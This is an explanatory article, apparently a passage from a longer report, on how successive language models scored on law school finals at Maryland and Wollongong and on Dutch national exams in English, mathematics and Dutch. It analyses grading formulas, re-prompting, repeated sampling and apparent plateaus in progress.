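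The gap between essays and problem questions appeared again and was starker. All ten AI papers, including those that failed overall, did better than the students on the essay and other open-ended questions, but they fell below the student average on questions that called for detailed legal analysis. Bard's paper must have earned very little on the case study to finish with 17 marks. Alimardani told UOWTV, the university's student news outlet, that models are good at essays and short answers because these are "not that complicated". That somewhat understates how hard essays can be, but general questions do reward fluent summaries, which language models produce easily.

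None of the ten papers contained invented legal principles, unlike the Hong Kong answers. Alimardani suspected that the companies had trained their models to avoid inventions by answering cautiously, which left the answers short on detail. Markers of a problem question give marks for each issue a student finds and works through, so a cautious answer can score badly even if it contains no errors.

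### Three years of Maryland finals

Both of those studies tested models at only one point in time. The University of Maryland's law school has repeated the exercise with successive OpenAI models, so its series is the best record of how chatbots' law exam grades have changed. The professors set new exams each time, and the mix of courses and graders varied.

GPT-4's first grades at Maryland were unimpressive. In 2023 it got a B in tax and in partnership tax, a B- in property, a C in constitutional law and in law and economics, and a C- in criminal law, according to the paper's title as listed in *From C Student to Valedictorian* (Wagner 2025), a blog post by the head of a legal software company. The criminal law analysis was so poor that, in the professors' words, it "could have resulted in the client going to jail". On the scale used for the Minnesota results, where an A+ is 4.33, the six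 grades average 2.39, against ChatGPT's 2.25 a few months earlier. The two schools grade differently, but these professors' grades show no obvious equivalent of the jump from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the bar exam that OpenAI reported between the two models.

At Maryland, GPT-4's income tax score also rose by nearly 50% when the professors asked it to set out its reasoning and calculations "in painstaking detail", according to Wagner. At Minnesota, ChatGPT had scored lower on tax when given a similar request. One plausible reason for the difference is that writing out the steps helps only if the model gets most of them right, and GPT-4 was much more reliable at arithmetic than its predecessor. However, the exams and the exact wording of the prompts also differed.

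In the next round, in autumn 2023, the answers of GPT-4-turbo would have earned grades from B+ to D. Then came o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which the professors ran on eight finals in spring 2025. They set its "reasoning effort", which controls how much work the model does before it answers, to "high". TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* carries the summary by Andrew Blair-Stanek and six colleagues, and Mohandass (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Becomes a Star Law Student, Study Reveals*, gives the grades by subject:

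| Course | o3's grade |
|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | A+ |
| Professional Responsibility | A+ |
| Property | A+ |
| Income Taxation | A |
| Criminal Procedure | A- |
| Secured Transactions | B+ |
| Torts | B+ |
| Administrative Law | B |

The professors graded these answers on the same curve as their students, though the marking was not truly blind. The average was 3.79, 1.4 points higher than GPT-4's two years earlier. Constitutional law went from a C to an A+, property from a B- to an A+ and income tax from a B to an A. Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, quoted a Reuters report that the new models could "ace most law school final exams", which is a fair description because five of the eight grades were A- or better.

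The rise is also too large for differences in exam papers and classes to explain. o3's lowest grade in 2025 equalled GPT-4's highest in 2023. That year, teachers in Hong Kong and Wollongong had found that models wrote good general essays but poor legal analysis. o3 could not have earned three A+ grades at an American law school without handling hypothetical facts well. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that another language model got a perfect score on an official LSAT, which points to the same improvement in reasoning models.

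### The overruled case, the missing instructions and the class notes

Blair-Stanek and colleagues thought that two of o3's lower grades had simple causes. They attributed the B in administrative law to a change in the law. Since 1984, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron*, American courts had generally deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Wagner notes that o3's training data ended four weeks before that ruling. When o3 took the exam in spring 2025, its training data therefore still reflected the old rule, while the students had presumably spent part of the term on its replacement.

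The model got its B+ in secured transactions, the law of loans backed by property such as equipment or stock, because the professors mistakenly left a key part of the exam instructions out of its prompt.

These explanations count almost fully when the question is whether a student could cheat with a chatbot. A student taking administrative law in 2025 would know about *Loper Bright*, could paste in a summary, and would hardly forget to include the instructions. When the question is what the model can do, the missing instructions are still a good excuse, because it couldn't follow directions it never received. The missing ruling is a weaker excuse. It reveals nothing about the model's reasoning, but a lawyer who advised a client on the basis of *Chevron* in 2025 would be giving wrong advice, so the exam was right to take marks off. A model that could look up recent cases might well avoid the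 error, but the grade would then measure the model and the search tool together.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues call their explanations for the low grades likely, and they seem so, though the other B+, in torts, has no such explanation. But an A+ may also reflect luck, such as a question that closely resembled one in the training data, so correcting only the low grades is lopsided.

The professors ran o3 on the torts exam a second time with the full class notes, about 70,000 words, to see whether course material would help, and o3 did slightly worse. The notes had seemed an obvious remedy because ChatGPT had lost marks at Minnesota by straying into topics the class had never covered. The professors' explanation was that models often perform worse when given more text, because the useful parts are mixed with a lot of irrelevant material.

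This seems to conflict with Wollongong, where papers written with lecture transcripts and slides did far better than papers written without them. But the Wollongong papers also had detailed instructions, which may have produced the gain. The models there also started from a much lower level than o3, so they had more to gain from the lectures. The Maryland study tested the notes on a single exam, and a slight drop on one script could just as easily come from ordinary variation between two runs of the same model. The experiment does not support the idea that more course material always helps, but it is only weak evidence that notes do harm.

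For the following round, Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed giving the model any relevant new cases, all the exam instructions, and a syllabus or a list of the cases covered, instead of the full notes.

### Did progress stop in 2026?

In spring 2026 the Maryland professors repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, at a new, higher effort setting called "xhigh". Blair-Stanek and Tobin report that it did not noticeably outperform o3 and may have done worse, and they suggest that progress on law exams may be levelling off. The ABA Journal reported the finding in an article titled *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*, which answered "Maybe not".

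GPT-5.5 got two A+ grades and one B+, with five grades in between. The published summary lists those five as "three As" and then "two As", so one group has evidently lost a minus sign. Since the list runs from high to low, the likeliest reading is three As and two A- grades, which gives an average of 3.92. If the three were the A- grades, the average is 3.88. The choice makes little difference to the comparison with o3, and the choice of measure makes a lot:

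| Measure | o3, spring 2025 | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A+ grades | 3 | 2 |
| Grades of A- or better | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Lowest grade | B | B+ |
| Average of all eight grades | 3.79 | 3.88 or 3.92 |
| Average without o3's two explained grades | 4.00 (six exams) | 3.88 or 3.92 (eight exams) |

GPT-5.5 is ahead by about a tenth of a point when all the grades are counted, and o3 is ahead by about the same amount when administrative law and secured transactions are left out. Someone who cares most about top grades would prefer o3, and someone who wants a model that rarely does badly would prefer GPT-5.5. Blair-Stanek and Tobin suggest a decline because of the two explained grades, which is reasonable for estimating what o3 could have done with proper inputs. But that compares six corrected grades with eight uncorrected ones, and GPT-5.5 may have had bad luck too.

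Neither difference is large enough to take seriously. Grades varied so much from exam to exam that the gap between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.22 points, around two to three times the gap. The grades are consistent with a real improvement of a full grade step, from A- to A, but also with a small decline. Blair-Stanek and Tobin acknowledge that the result may be noise in a small sample.

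The two models also sat different exams. Because of the curve, GPT-5.5 could have written better answers than o3 and received the same grades if the 2026 students were stronger or the questions suited those students better. Such differences mattered little when a model went from a C to an A+, but they matter a great deal in judging a change of a tenth of a point.

The grading scale also stops at A+, so a script slightly better than the best student's gets the same grade as one that is far better. o3 averaged 3.79, so its successor could have gained at most 0.54 points, even with an A+ on every exam. The gain from GPT-4 to o3 was 1.4 points. Some flattening of the grades was therefore bound to happen, whether or not the models kept improving.

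The ceiling does not explain everything, though. GPT-5.5 missed an A+ on six of the eight exams, so it had room to do better. If models were still improving at law exams as fast as they did between 2023 and 2025, one would expect more than two A+ grades. Blair-Stanek and Tobin rightly call the result "far short of superhuman". The evidence supports a slowdown better than a stop, and much better than a decline.

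Blair-Stanek and Tobin also point to plateaus on other legal benchmarks. Scores from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms and runs its own test of legal tasks, seem to fit. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 91.7% on the test, against 91.0% for GPT-5.4. But this test also has a ceiling, because GPT-5.5 already had perfect scores on 43% of the tasks and a better model could not improve on those. GPT-5.4 was also the model just before GPT-5.5, so a small gain is less surprising than it would be after a year.

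Exam grades stop at A+, but comparing answers in pairs can measure improvement beyond that, because a better model can keep winning more often, including against older models. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind that contracts students ask, answered them, and then judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing which came from a person and which from a model. The models' answers won about 75% of the time on average and did about as well as those of the best professor in the group.

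That study tested tutoring answers at one point in time, so it cannot show whether progress on exams has slowed. Its method could show this if professors gave o3 and GPT-5.5 the same new exams and compared the answers in pairs, because differences in class, exam paper and top grade would then not affect the comparison. Blair-Stanek and Tobin plan further rounds in future semesters, and adding the older model to each round would create little work for them beyond the marking.

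## How did ChatGPT and GPT-4 do on the Dutch English exams?

Results on national exams are easier to compare than grades on Maryland's curved finals, because everyone in a sitting answers the same questions and markers follow one official answer key. De Winter took advantage of this to test ChatGPT on three Dutch national English exams in late December 2022, and GPT-4 on the same exams in March 2023, three days after its release.

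The grades are now out of date, but the study is still useful because de Winter recorded how often the chatbot needed help and how much its answers changed when it took the same exam again.

### Reading passages and a strict answer key

Every VWO pupil has to take the national English exam, which tests only reading, using texts such as newspaper articles. A recent example is *Opgavenboekje centraal schriftelijk examen Engels vwo 2025 tijdvak 1* (2025), from Examenblad, the official website for the exams. It has 42 questions on 12 texts, and pupils get two and a half hours. Most questions are multiple choice. One asks for the main point of a paragraph about imitation leather, and another asks whether "Again", "Even so", "Instead" or "Therefore" fits a gap. The open questions ask pupils, for instance, to put three sentences in the right order, give the number of the paragraph that strays from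 the main story, or explain a pun.

Markers have little freedom. Under CvTE's *Correctievoorschrift centraal schriftelijk examen Engels vwo 2026 tijdvak 1* (2026), a multiple-choice question has one right letter, worth one point, and a pupil who gives two letters gets nothing. If a question asks for one reason and the pupil gives three, only the first counts. A typical two-point question lists four statements and asks whether the text makes each of them. Four right answers earn two points, three earn one, and two or fewer earn nothing. A pupil who guessed at random would average less than 0.4 points.

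Pupils must answer open questions in Dutch unless the question allows English, and an answer in the wrong language gets zero. Markers don't deduct points for language errors, because the exam tests reading comprehension. Two teachers from different schools mark every script.

Neither marker may depart from the key, even if it seems wrong. They can report the problem to CvTE, which sometimes changes the key after the exam. In 2026 it changed the key for question 42 from B only to B or C, according to Examenblad's *aanvulling op het correctievoorschrift 2026-1* (2026). So a candidate who loses a point on a reading question may not have misread the text.

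### Three papers, one entered by hand and one by script

De Winter used the exams from May, June and July 2022, all later than the models' knowledge cutoff. Together they had 124 questions worth 141 points. Of these questions, 92 were multiple choice, usually with four options, and guessing would earn about 24 of their 92 points. The other 32 were open questions with short answers, such as a keyword, a paragraph number or a row of yes/no judgments.

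De Winter tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT, which ran on a model called GPT-3.5 and was the same version Choi used at Minnesota. De Winter held a single conversation for each exam on ChatGPT's website, entering each text and then its questions one at a time. Before each question, de Winter instructed ChatGPT to base its answer on the text above and, for multiple choice, to pick one of the listed letters.

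For GPT-4, de Winter wrote a script that read the exam booklets, grouped the questions by reading passage and sent each group to the model through OpenAI's API. De Winter set the temperature to 0 and instructed GPT-4 to give only the question numbers and answers. The script left in page numbers, headers and stray spaces, and cleaning up the text did not seem to make the answers more accurate. Each exam took about 40 seconds.

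A colleague marked all the answers using the official booklets, knowing that a chatbot had written them, and de Winter checked the marks. De Winter also published the supplementary data, including a record of the exchanges with ChatGPT.

### From points to grades

Dutch schools have used the same formula since the exams of 2000. CvTE's *Regeling van het College voor Toetsen en Examens van 15 maart 2021* (2021) sets it out as:

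grade = 9 × (points earned ÷ points available) + N

ChatGPT earned 41 of the 49 points on the May 2022 English paper, a grade of 7.9. The grade is nine times the fraction of points earned, plus N, a correction for how hard the paper was. When N is 1.0, grades run from 1 for a blank script to 10 for a perfect one. CvTE's *Normering 2022 eerste tijdvak vwo en havo* (2022) sets N at 0.4 for this paper, so the calculation is 9 × 41/49 + 0.4 = 7.93.

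Only one VWO subject in that sitting, Frisian, had a correction lower than 0.4. Candidates in English earned 73% of the points on average, according to *Normeringstermen en bijbehorende resultaten voor vwo vakken 1e tijdvak 2022* (2022) by Cito, the institute that develops the exams. With a correction (N) of 1.0, ChatGPT's 41 points would have earned a grade of 8.5.

With an N of 0.4, the main formula would give a perfect score only a 9.4. CvTE therefore counts down from 10 for the highest scores, and each missing point lowers the grade by twice as much as usual. GPT-4's 46 points on the May paper get an 8.9 this way, instead of the main formula's 8.8.

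The correction was 0.2 for the June paper and 0.5 for the July paper, as CvTE announced in *Normering 2022 tweede tijdvak vwo en havo* (2022) and *Normering 2022 derde tijdvak vwo en havo* (2022). Both papers were worth 46 points, so a score of 30 earned a 6.1 in June and a 6.4 in July.

The table shows the points for each run, with the grade in brackets. "First replies" excludes answers that ChatGPT gave only after re-prompting. De Winter tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4.

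| Paper | Points available | GPT-3.5, first replies | GPT-3.5, re-prompted | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 49 | 36 (7.0) | 41 (7.9) | 46 (8.9) | 44 (8.5) |
| June 2022 | 46 | 30 (6.1) | 35 (7.0) | 40 (8.0) | 40 (8.0) |
| July 2022 | 46 | 30 (6.4) | 33 (7.0) | 39 (8.1) | 38 (7.9) |
| Total points (average grade) | 141 | 96 (6.5) | 109 (7.3) | 125 (8.3) | 122 (8.1) |

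All of these grades are above 5.5, the average a pupil needs across all subjects for a diploma. De Winter calls ChatGPT's 7.3 comparable to the pupils' mean of 6.99. However, the 7.3 is an average over three papers, while the 6.99 comes from the May paper alone, because the pupils' results on the other two were not public. On the May paper, ChatGPT got a 7.0 without re-prompting, about the same as the pupils' mean, and a 7.9 with it, almost a full grade higher.

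The May exam and its candidates were fairly ordinary. In Examenblad's *Quick scan 22107 VWO Engels 2022 tijdvak 1* (2022), 67% of the 1,287 respondents, presumably teachers, thought the exam was neither too hard nor too easy. Candidates that year were weaker on average than before the pandemic, except in English, according to Examenblad's *Vaardigheid Examenkandidaten 2022*.

De Winter also breaks the results down by question type and reports that GPT-3.5 had some trouble with one-point open questions. It earned 79%, 68% and 77% of the points for those questions on the three papers, against 84%, 76% and 72% of all points, so the trouble was slight and did not appear on the third paper. At least one of the GPT-4 percentages is wrong. The June version is listed as answering 63% of the multiple-choice questions on the June paper correctly, which would mean it lost 12 points on them, but it lost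 only six on the whole paper. The totals in the table are more reliable, since they all agree with the official formula.

### What re-prompting was worth

ChatGPT's first reply to 18 of the 124 questions was unusable. Sometimes it picked none of the options, made up a new question, or replied that the text did not contain enough information. One question asked which of five phrases filled a gap in a text about terrorists. ChatGPT instead discussed in general terms whether terrorists tend to be poor. When De Winter repeated the question, ChatGPT chose the phrase "little to lose".

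De Winter re-prompted ChatGPT once or twice on each of these questions, and it eventually answered 15 of them. These answers added 13 points, five each on the May and June papers and three on the July paper. If all 15 had been multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing would have added about four points. ChatGPT evidently understood most of these texts well enough to answer, but at first had failed to do what the questions asked.

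On the May paper, the five extra points moved ChatGPT from the 46th percentile to the 76th among 35,698 pupils. Five points is about three quarters of a standard deviation (6.48 points), but many pupils score near the middle, so the gain took ChatGPT past roughly 10,700 more of them. A report that gave only one of the two results would make ChatGPT look like either an average reader or a clearly above-average one.

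The re-prompts revealed little about the correct answers, because De Winter asked again when ChatGPT had given no usable answer, not when an answer was wrong. The doubtful cases are those in which ChatGPT replied that the text did not contain enough information. A pupil who wrote that would have been wrong, and asking again implies that the text does contain an answer.

The right figure is 7.3 for judging the risk of cheating and 6.5 for judging what the model could do on its own. The 7.3 probably also better reflects its reading comprehension alone, given how many points the late answers earned.

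De Winter also ran a later version of GPT-3.5 through the API without re-prompting. It got 5.7, 6.7 and 7.0, which also averages 6.5. On the May paper, it left seven of the 43 questions unanswered and scored 29 points, which gave it the 5.7. De Winter found these results unsatisfactory and did not pursue them, but they suggest that the 6.5 was not peculiar to ChatGPT's website.

The low first-reply grades also affect the comparison between the two models. GPT-4 averaged 8.3 and GPT-3.5 averaged 7.3, but GPT-3.5 had help and GPT-4 had none. When neither had help, the gap was 1.8. The two runs also differed in other ways, such as GPT-4 receiving all the questions on a text at once while GPT-3.5 got them one at a time. These differences may explain part of the gap, but probably not much of it, given GPT-3.5's results through the API.

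### The same paper fifty times

GPT-4 still made mistakes on every paper, and de Winter wanted to know whether the model could identify them. Asking it to rate the difficulty of each question gave nothing useful. De Winter then tried self-consistency, which means asking the same question many times and seeing how often the answers agree. De Winter gave the model each paper 50 times, with the temperature set to 1 so that the answers would vary.

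The choice of 50 repetitions was a compromise. With few repetitions, an uncertain model may give the same answer every time by luck, while with very many, even a rare slip makes a question look uncertain. Luck still matters at 50, since a model that gives its most common answer 98% of the time will give it in all 50 attempts about 36% of the time.

De Winter sorted the 124 questions by how the answers came out, counting an answer that earned only some of the available points as wrong:

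| Result over 50 attempts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 97 | 94 |
| The same wrong answer every time | 4 | 5 |
| Answers varied | 23 | 25 |
| Varied, and right at temperature 0 | 13 | 11 |
| Varied, and wrong at temperature 0 | 10 | 14 |

The March version was right on 97 of the 101 questions (96%) where it gave the same answer every time. On the other 23, where its answers varied, its most likely answer was right only 13 times (57%). Agreement between attempts is therefore a good sign of whether to trust an answer. Checking only the 23 questions with varying answers, less than a fifth of the total, would catch 10 of the March version's 14 mistakes.

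Repeating the questions would not reveal the other four mistakes, because GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer to each one all 50 times. Repetition shows how consistent a model's answers are, and a consistent answer can still be wrong. The 13 false alarms matter less, since they only take up some of the checker's time.

Wang and colleagues had instead used repetition to improve the answers, by having the model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer as the final one. De Winter found no such benefit. Averaged over the 50 attempts, the March version got 8.11 and the June version 8.21, about the same as their 8.3 and 8.1 at temperature 0.

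The reason is that GPT-4 had to give a letter immediately, without writing out any reasoning. At temperature 0 it picks the most likely letter, and at temperature 1 that same letter will usually come up most often over many attempts, so a vote among the attempts tends to return the same answer as temperature 0. A vote can help when a model writes out its reasoning first, because many different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. The most likely single line may end in a mistake even when most of the others end correctly, and a vote can then correct it.

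Pupils also earned fewer points on the questions that GPT-4 missed or answered inconsistently, so De Winter suggests that exam boards could use the method to estimate how hard a new exam is before pupils sit it.

### Did GPT-4 get worse between March and June?

OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that the new version did much worse than the March version on some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, and was less willing to answer sensitive questions. This worried people who relied on the model. It also raised doubts about exam studies, because a grade earned in March might no longer apply in June.

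The Dutch exams showed no overall decline from the March version to the June version. The June version earned 122 points and the March version 125. On the May paper, the June version scored 44 points and the March version 46, a gap that looks larger in percentiles (91st against 97th). Over 50 attempts at that paper, however, they averaged 44.54 and 44.58 points. Across all three papers, the June version was slightly ahead when de Winter averaged the attempts and slightly behind at temperature 0, as one would expect if the two were equally good.

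The March and June versions had similar totals, but many of their individual answers differed. By the counts in the table, at temperature 0 the March version got 14 questions wrong and the June version got 19 wrong, but only nine of the mistakes were the same. On one question, the March version gave the wrong answer, C, in 49 of 50 attempts, while the June version gave the right answer, B, in all 50. An update can therefore reverse some errors even when the model had made them in nearly every attempt.

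De Winter suggests the totals stayed steady because OpenAI, as far as anyone outside the company knew, had kept the underlying model and changed only its fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds. De Winter could not explain the reversal on that one question, except to note that very small changes in a prompt could have large effects. The evidence is good enough to conclude that GPT-4's general level on these exams held steady, but not to predict how a new version would answer any particular question, and it doesn't cover tasks such as identifying primes.

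### The limits of a second-language reading test

De Winter names two limits on what the grades mean. The first is that CvTE wrote the exam for Dutch speakers. CvTE had estimated that earlier VWO English exams tested at level C1, the second highest of six levels on the European scale for language learners, and that a candidate needed at least 64% of the points to show that level. ChatGPT's weakest first-reply scores, 30 out of 46, are just over 65%. That is impressive for a learner of English, but GPT-3.5 learned from an enormous quantity of English text.

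The second is that the exam is only one kind of verbal test. De Winter had tried both models on various online tests beforehand. They were good at the verbal analogies common in IQ tests but had trouble with puzzles that required keeping track of several facts, such as which guest was staying in which hotel room. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile in the verbal section of the GRE, an American admission test for postgraduate study, but only about the 54th in writing. A reading exam answered mostly with multiple-choice letters and keywords would not reveal a weakness in writing.

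Chatbots could also do much worse on a reading exam in another language. In May 2023, a contributor to the Dutch language and literature site Neerlandistiek gave chatbots the national exam in Frisian, a minority language of the northern Netherlands. Neerlandistiek's *Chatbot fraudeert bij het eindexamen Fries* (2023) reports that ChatGPT could not even begin to answer after several attempts and did not connect the questions to the text it had just received. It got a 1, the lowest possible grade. Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4, earned 18 of the 48 points. ChatGPT had had no such trouble with the texts of the Dutch and French exams. This was one person's informal trial, but ChatGPT failed so completely that a better prompt would probably not have brought its result close to the English ones.

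## What did newer models score on Dutch mathematics and other subjects?

A reading exam shows little about how well a model calculates, which was one of the early ChatGPT's worst weaknesses. On the Minnesota tax exam, it had done hardly better than guessing on the questions that required mathematics. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and a week later de Winter and colleagues submitted a study in which it got full marks on the Dutch national exam in Mathematics B. The same month, a University of Amsterdam researcher gave the model questions from Dutch-language exams, and it earned only 62% of the points.

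### A mathematics exam without its figures

Mathematics B is the VWO's abstract mathematics course. About 45% of VWO pupils took the exam in 2023, mostly those who lean towards science and engineering. The May 2023 paper had 19 questions worth 76 points, and pupils had three hours. The average score was 40.63 points, or 53%, compared with 73% on the 2022 English paper.

De Winter sent each question separately, in Dutch, to o1-preview and GPT-4o, and Dodou marked the answers against the official key. Because o1-preview could not take images, the prompts left out the figures and replaced wording that depended on them. For example, "this line" in one question became "the line y = q".

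Question 16, the hardest for pupils, shows how much a text-only version can preserve. Rectangle OABC has corners O(0,0), A(8,0), B(8,4) and C(0,4), and F is the midpoint of the bottom side, OA. P(0,p) is a point on the y-axis below O. The line through P and F meets the diagonal AC at D. A circle centred at M(4,2), the middle of the rectangle, passes through D, so its size depends on p. Pupils had to find the exact value of p for which the circle touches both the top and the bottom of the rectangle.

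M is 2 away from each of those sides, so the radius is 2. Two points on the diagonal are 2 away from M, and D is the lower one, (4 + 4/√5, 2 − 2/√5), because the line rises to the right after F. The line through D and F meets the y-axis at p = 2 − 2√5, or about −2.47. The question can be solved from the text alone, though a pupil with the drawing could see at once which point was D.

Both models took the whole exam twice:

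| Candidate | Points out of 76 | Pupils with that score or lower |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, first sitting | 76 | 100% |
| o1-preview, second sitting | 74 | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o, first sitting | 66 | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o, second sitting | 62 | 93.0% |
| Average pupil | 40.63 | |

Only 24 of the 16,414 pupils got all 76 points, and another 70 got 74 or 75. Both models did very well, including GPT-4o, which was not trained as a reasoning model.

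The exam probably understates the difference between GPT-4o and o1-preview, because o1-preview had no room to score higher. On the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition for American high school students, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved an average of 1.8 of 15 problems and the full o1 model solved 11.1.

### Did the missing figures make the exam harder?

De Winter and colleagues call their results conservative, partly because the models had to work out from words where lines and points lay. Question 11 supports this. The function f(x) = |sin x + ½√3| has its first two maxima to the right of the y-axis at A and B, and a second curve, g(x) = a + b sin x, has two consecutive "peaks" at the same points. A is about 1.87 high and B only about 0.13, but all the high points of a sine curve are equally high, so B must be a low point of g, which Dutch school mathematics also calls a peak. Pupils could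 see this in the original figure, which showed g as a dashed line. The models had to infer it. In 20 later attempts, o1-preview got the question wrong 5 times, and the missing figure may have caused some of those errors.

A description can also make a question easier, because the person who writes it has already read the drawing correctly. Models in 2024 were not very good at reading drawings. For *Kaleidoscope*, Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues (2025) collected 20,911 multiple-choice questions from real exams in 18 languages, including 1,018 in Dutch. Just over half of all the questions needed an image, and GPT-4o scored about 22 percentage points higher on the text-only ones. The image questions may have been harder in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed only to difficulty reading images. The models also did worse on diagrams (62.9%) than on photographs (81.5%), and the figures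 in a mathematics exam are mostly diagrams.

*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) tested models on questions from Japan's national school assessment, with and without the images. The images helped a lot in science, but their effect in mathematics was mixed. The same is likely to be true of the Dutch exam, where a missing drawing could hurt a model on question 11 but hardly matter on question 16. The Delft scores therefore measure how well the models solved the mathematics after a person had described the figures in words, and o1-preview's 76 does not show that it could have handled the printed paper.

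A student trying to cheat could not have photographed the exam paper and sent it to o1-preview. They would have had to type out each question and describe its figure, which takes time and some understanding of the figure.

The prompts were also in Dutch, although most training data is in English. De Winter and colleagues expected the language to make little difference in mathematics, and the scores were too high for it to have lowered them much.

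### The same questions twenty more times

o1-preview's second sitting cost it two points, both on question 16. De Winter and colleagues then gave it that question and two others twenty more times each:

| Question | Points available | Correct answers in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 14 |
| 11 | 3 | 15 |
| 16 | 6 | 12 |

The model had answered all three correctly in its first sitting. If these rates are about right, the attempts are independent and the model always answers the other 16 questions correctly, it would get full marks in just under a third of its sittings (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.315). Its average would be between 72 and 75 points, depending on how much partial credit its wrong answers earned. The perfect score was therefore somewhat lucky, though the model would nearly always have ranked among the best pupils.

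Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers correctly. A model that is right 12 times out of 20 could have a true rate of 40% or 80%. De Winter and colleagues also chose questions whose answers they had already seen vary, so answers to the other questions were probably more stable.

De Winter could not set the temperature to 0 this time because OpenAI had fixed o1-preview's at 1, so the researchers also ran GPT-4o at 1 to keep the comparison fair. GPT-4o's two scores differed by four points, as much as many pupils' scores differ from one another.

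The correct answer was the most common one on all three questions, so a vote among many attempts would have given o1-preview full marks on them. OpenAI reported a similar gain for o1 on the AIME, from 11.1 problems with one attempt to 12.5 with a vote among 64. Voting had not helped GPT-4 on the English exams, where it answered without writing out its reasoning. A pupil gets only one attempt, however, and a student who copied a single answer to question 16 from o1-preview would have had about a 40% chance of copying a wrong one.

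### Where the time went

o1-preview took nearly four times as long as GPT-4o over the 2023 paper and used more than three times as many tokens. These totals hide a large difference in how the two models spread their tokens over the questions. GPT-4o wrote between 437 and 1,181 tokens per question, so its longest answer was less than three times its shortest. o1-preview used 667 tokens on question 17 and 8,338 on question 16, over twelve times as many.

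Nearly all of the extra text from o1-preview was hidden. On question 16, 92% of its tokens were reasoning the user didn't see, and its visible solution was about 660 tokens long, compared with 852 for GPT-4o. A reasoning model can try one approach, find a contradiction and start again before it shows a solution, whereas GPT-4o had to work out its answer in the text it showed.

Longer chains also tended to go with wrong answers. Four of the 19 questions took almost half of o1-preview's tokens, and three of those four were the questions it sometimes got wrong. De Winter and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked the model one question from the 2024 exam 250 times. Correct answers took 33 seconds on average, compared with 151 for wrong ones. The researchers warn that the pattern may not hold for every question, since a short chain on a very hard question could mean the model missed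 the difficulty. A student with no answer key could still treat a long delay as a rough warning to check the answer.

### Why did the same models do worse on Dutch?

In September 2024, Maarten Sukel, a machine learning engineer and PhD researcher at the University of Amsterdam, ran a wider but much rougher test. Customers kept asking Sukel which model to use for products in Dutch, and most benchmarks did not focus on the language. Sukel gathered more than 12,000 exam PDFs, extracted pairs of questions and answers, and had language models both answer the questions and grade the results. *I Spent My Money on Benchmarking LLMs on Dutch Exams* (Sukel, 2024) describes the project as a "first go".

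The number of PDFs suggests a test of every school subject, but Sukel took the questions from the exams in Dutch as a first language, which mainly test reading comprehension. The exams covered several levels, from the vocational stream, VMBO, to the VWO. Towards Data Science, the online publication that carried the article, reported these shares of the available points:

| Model | Share of points |
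|---|---|
| o1-mini | 66.75% |
| GPT-4o | 62.32% |
| o1-preview | 61.91% |

o1-mini is a smaller and cheaper model than o1-preview. All the models did better on VMBO questions than on VWO questions.

These scores are far below o1-preview's 76 out of 76, but a share of points means little without pupils' results on the same questions. A pupil with 62% on the 2023 mathematics exam would have been well above average. Under the standard Dutch formula, with a correction of 1.0, 62% is a 6.6 and 66.75% is a 7.0, both comfortable passes. A more informative comparison is with English, where GPT-4 had earned 89% of the points on three VWO reading papers a year and a half earlier.

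The type of question probably explains part of that difference. About three quarters of the questions on the English papers were multiple choice. According to Cito's *VWO Nederlands 2025 tijdvak 1* (2025), 22 of the first 31 questions on the 2025 Dutch paper were open, and these carried 46 of the 58 points. An open answer has to contain the elements listed in the answer key, so a model can understand a text and still lose points by stressing the wrong thing. Pupils practise writing such answers. A teacher complained in Neerlandistiek's *Het eindexamen Nederlands is nog steeds achterlijk* (2024) that some question types test pupils' test-taking skill, and that the marking instructions encourage a formalistic approach. If so, a model without that practice would have lost points for reasons other than poor reading.

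Extracting questions automatically from thousands of PDFs can also produce questions that nobody could answer, for example because a passage or image is missing. Any unanswerable question in Sukel's set would have lowered every model's score, however good the model was. Ploeger and Zhang (2024) removed such questions by hand from their public dataset of past questions, *Multiple Choice Questions of the Dutch Central Exam 1999-2024*, and still warned of possible errors. De Winter and colleagues at Delft had used only the 2023 and 2024 mathematics exams and had prepared a separate prompt for each question.

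Automatic grading probably lowered the models' scores less. In Neerlandistiek's *ChatGPT kijkt het eindexamen na* (2024), chatbots marked 29 candidates' answers to one question from that year's VWO Dutch exam. The chatbots were slightly stricter than the human markers, with an average difference of about 5%. The trial was informal and limited to one question, but a difference of that size would explain only a small part of the gap between 62% and 89%.

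Sukel concluded that o1-preview was far too expensive for its results. That is reasonable advice for someone building a product that reads Dutch texts, since GPT-4o scored about the same at a lower price, but it is weaker evidence about the models' abilities. OpenAI recommended o1-mini for mathematics, science and programming tasks that need little general knowledge, so its lead over o1-preview on a reading test is surprising and could be due to faults in the questions or grading. Long reasoning may also help less in reading comprehension, where there are often no intermediate steps to check.

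### No published Dutch results for the models of 2025 and 2026

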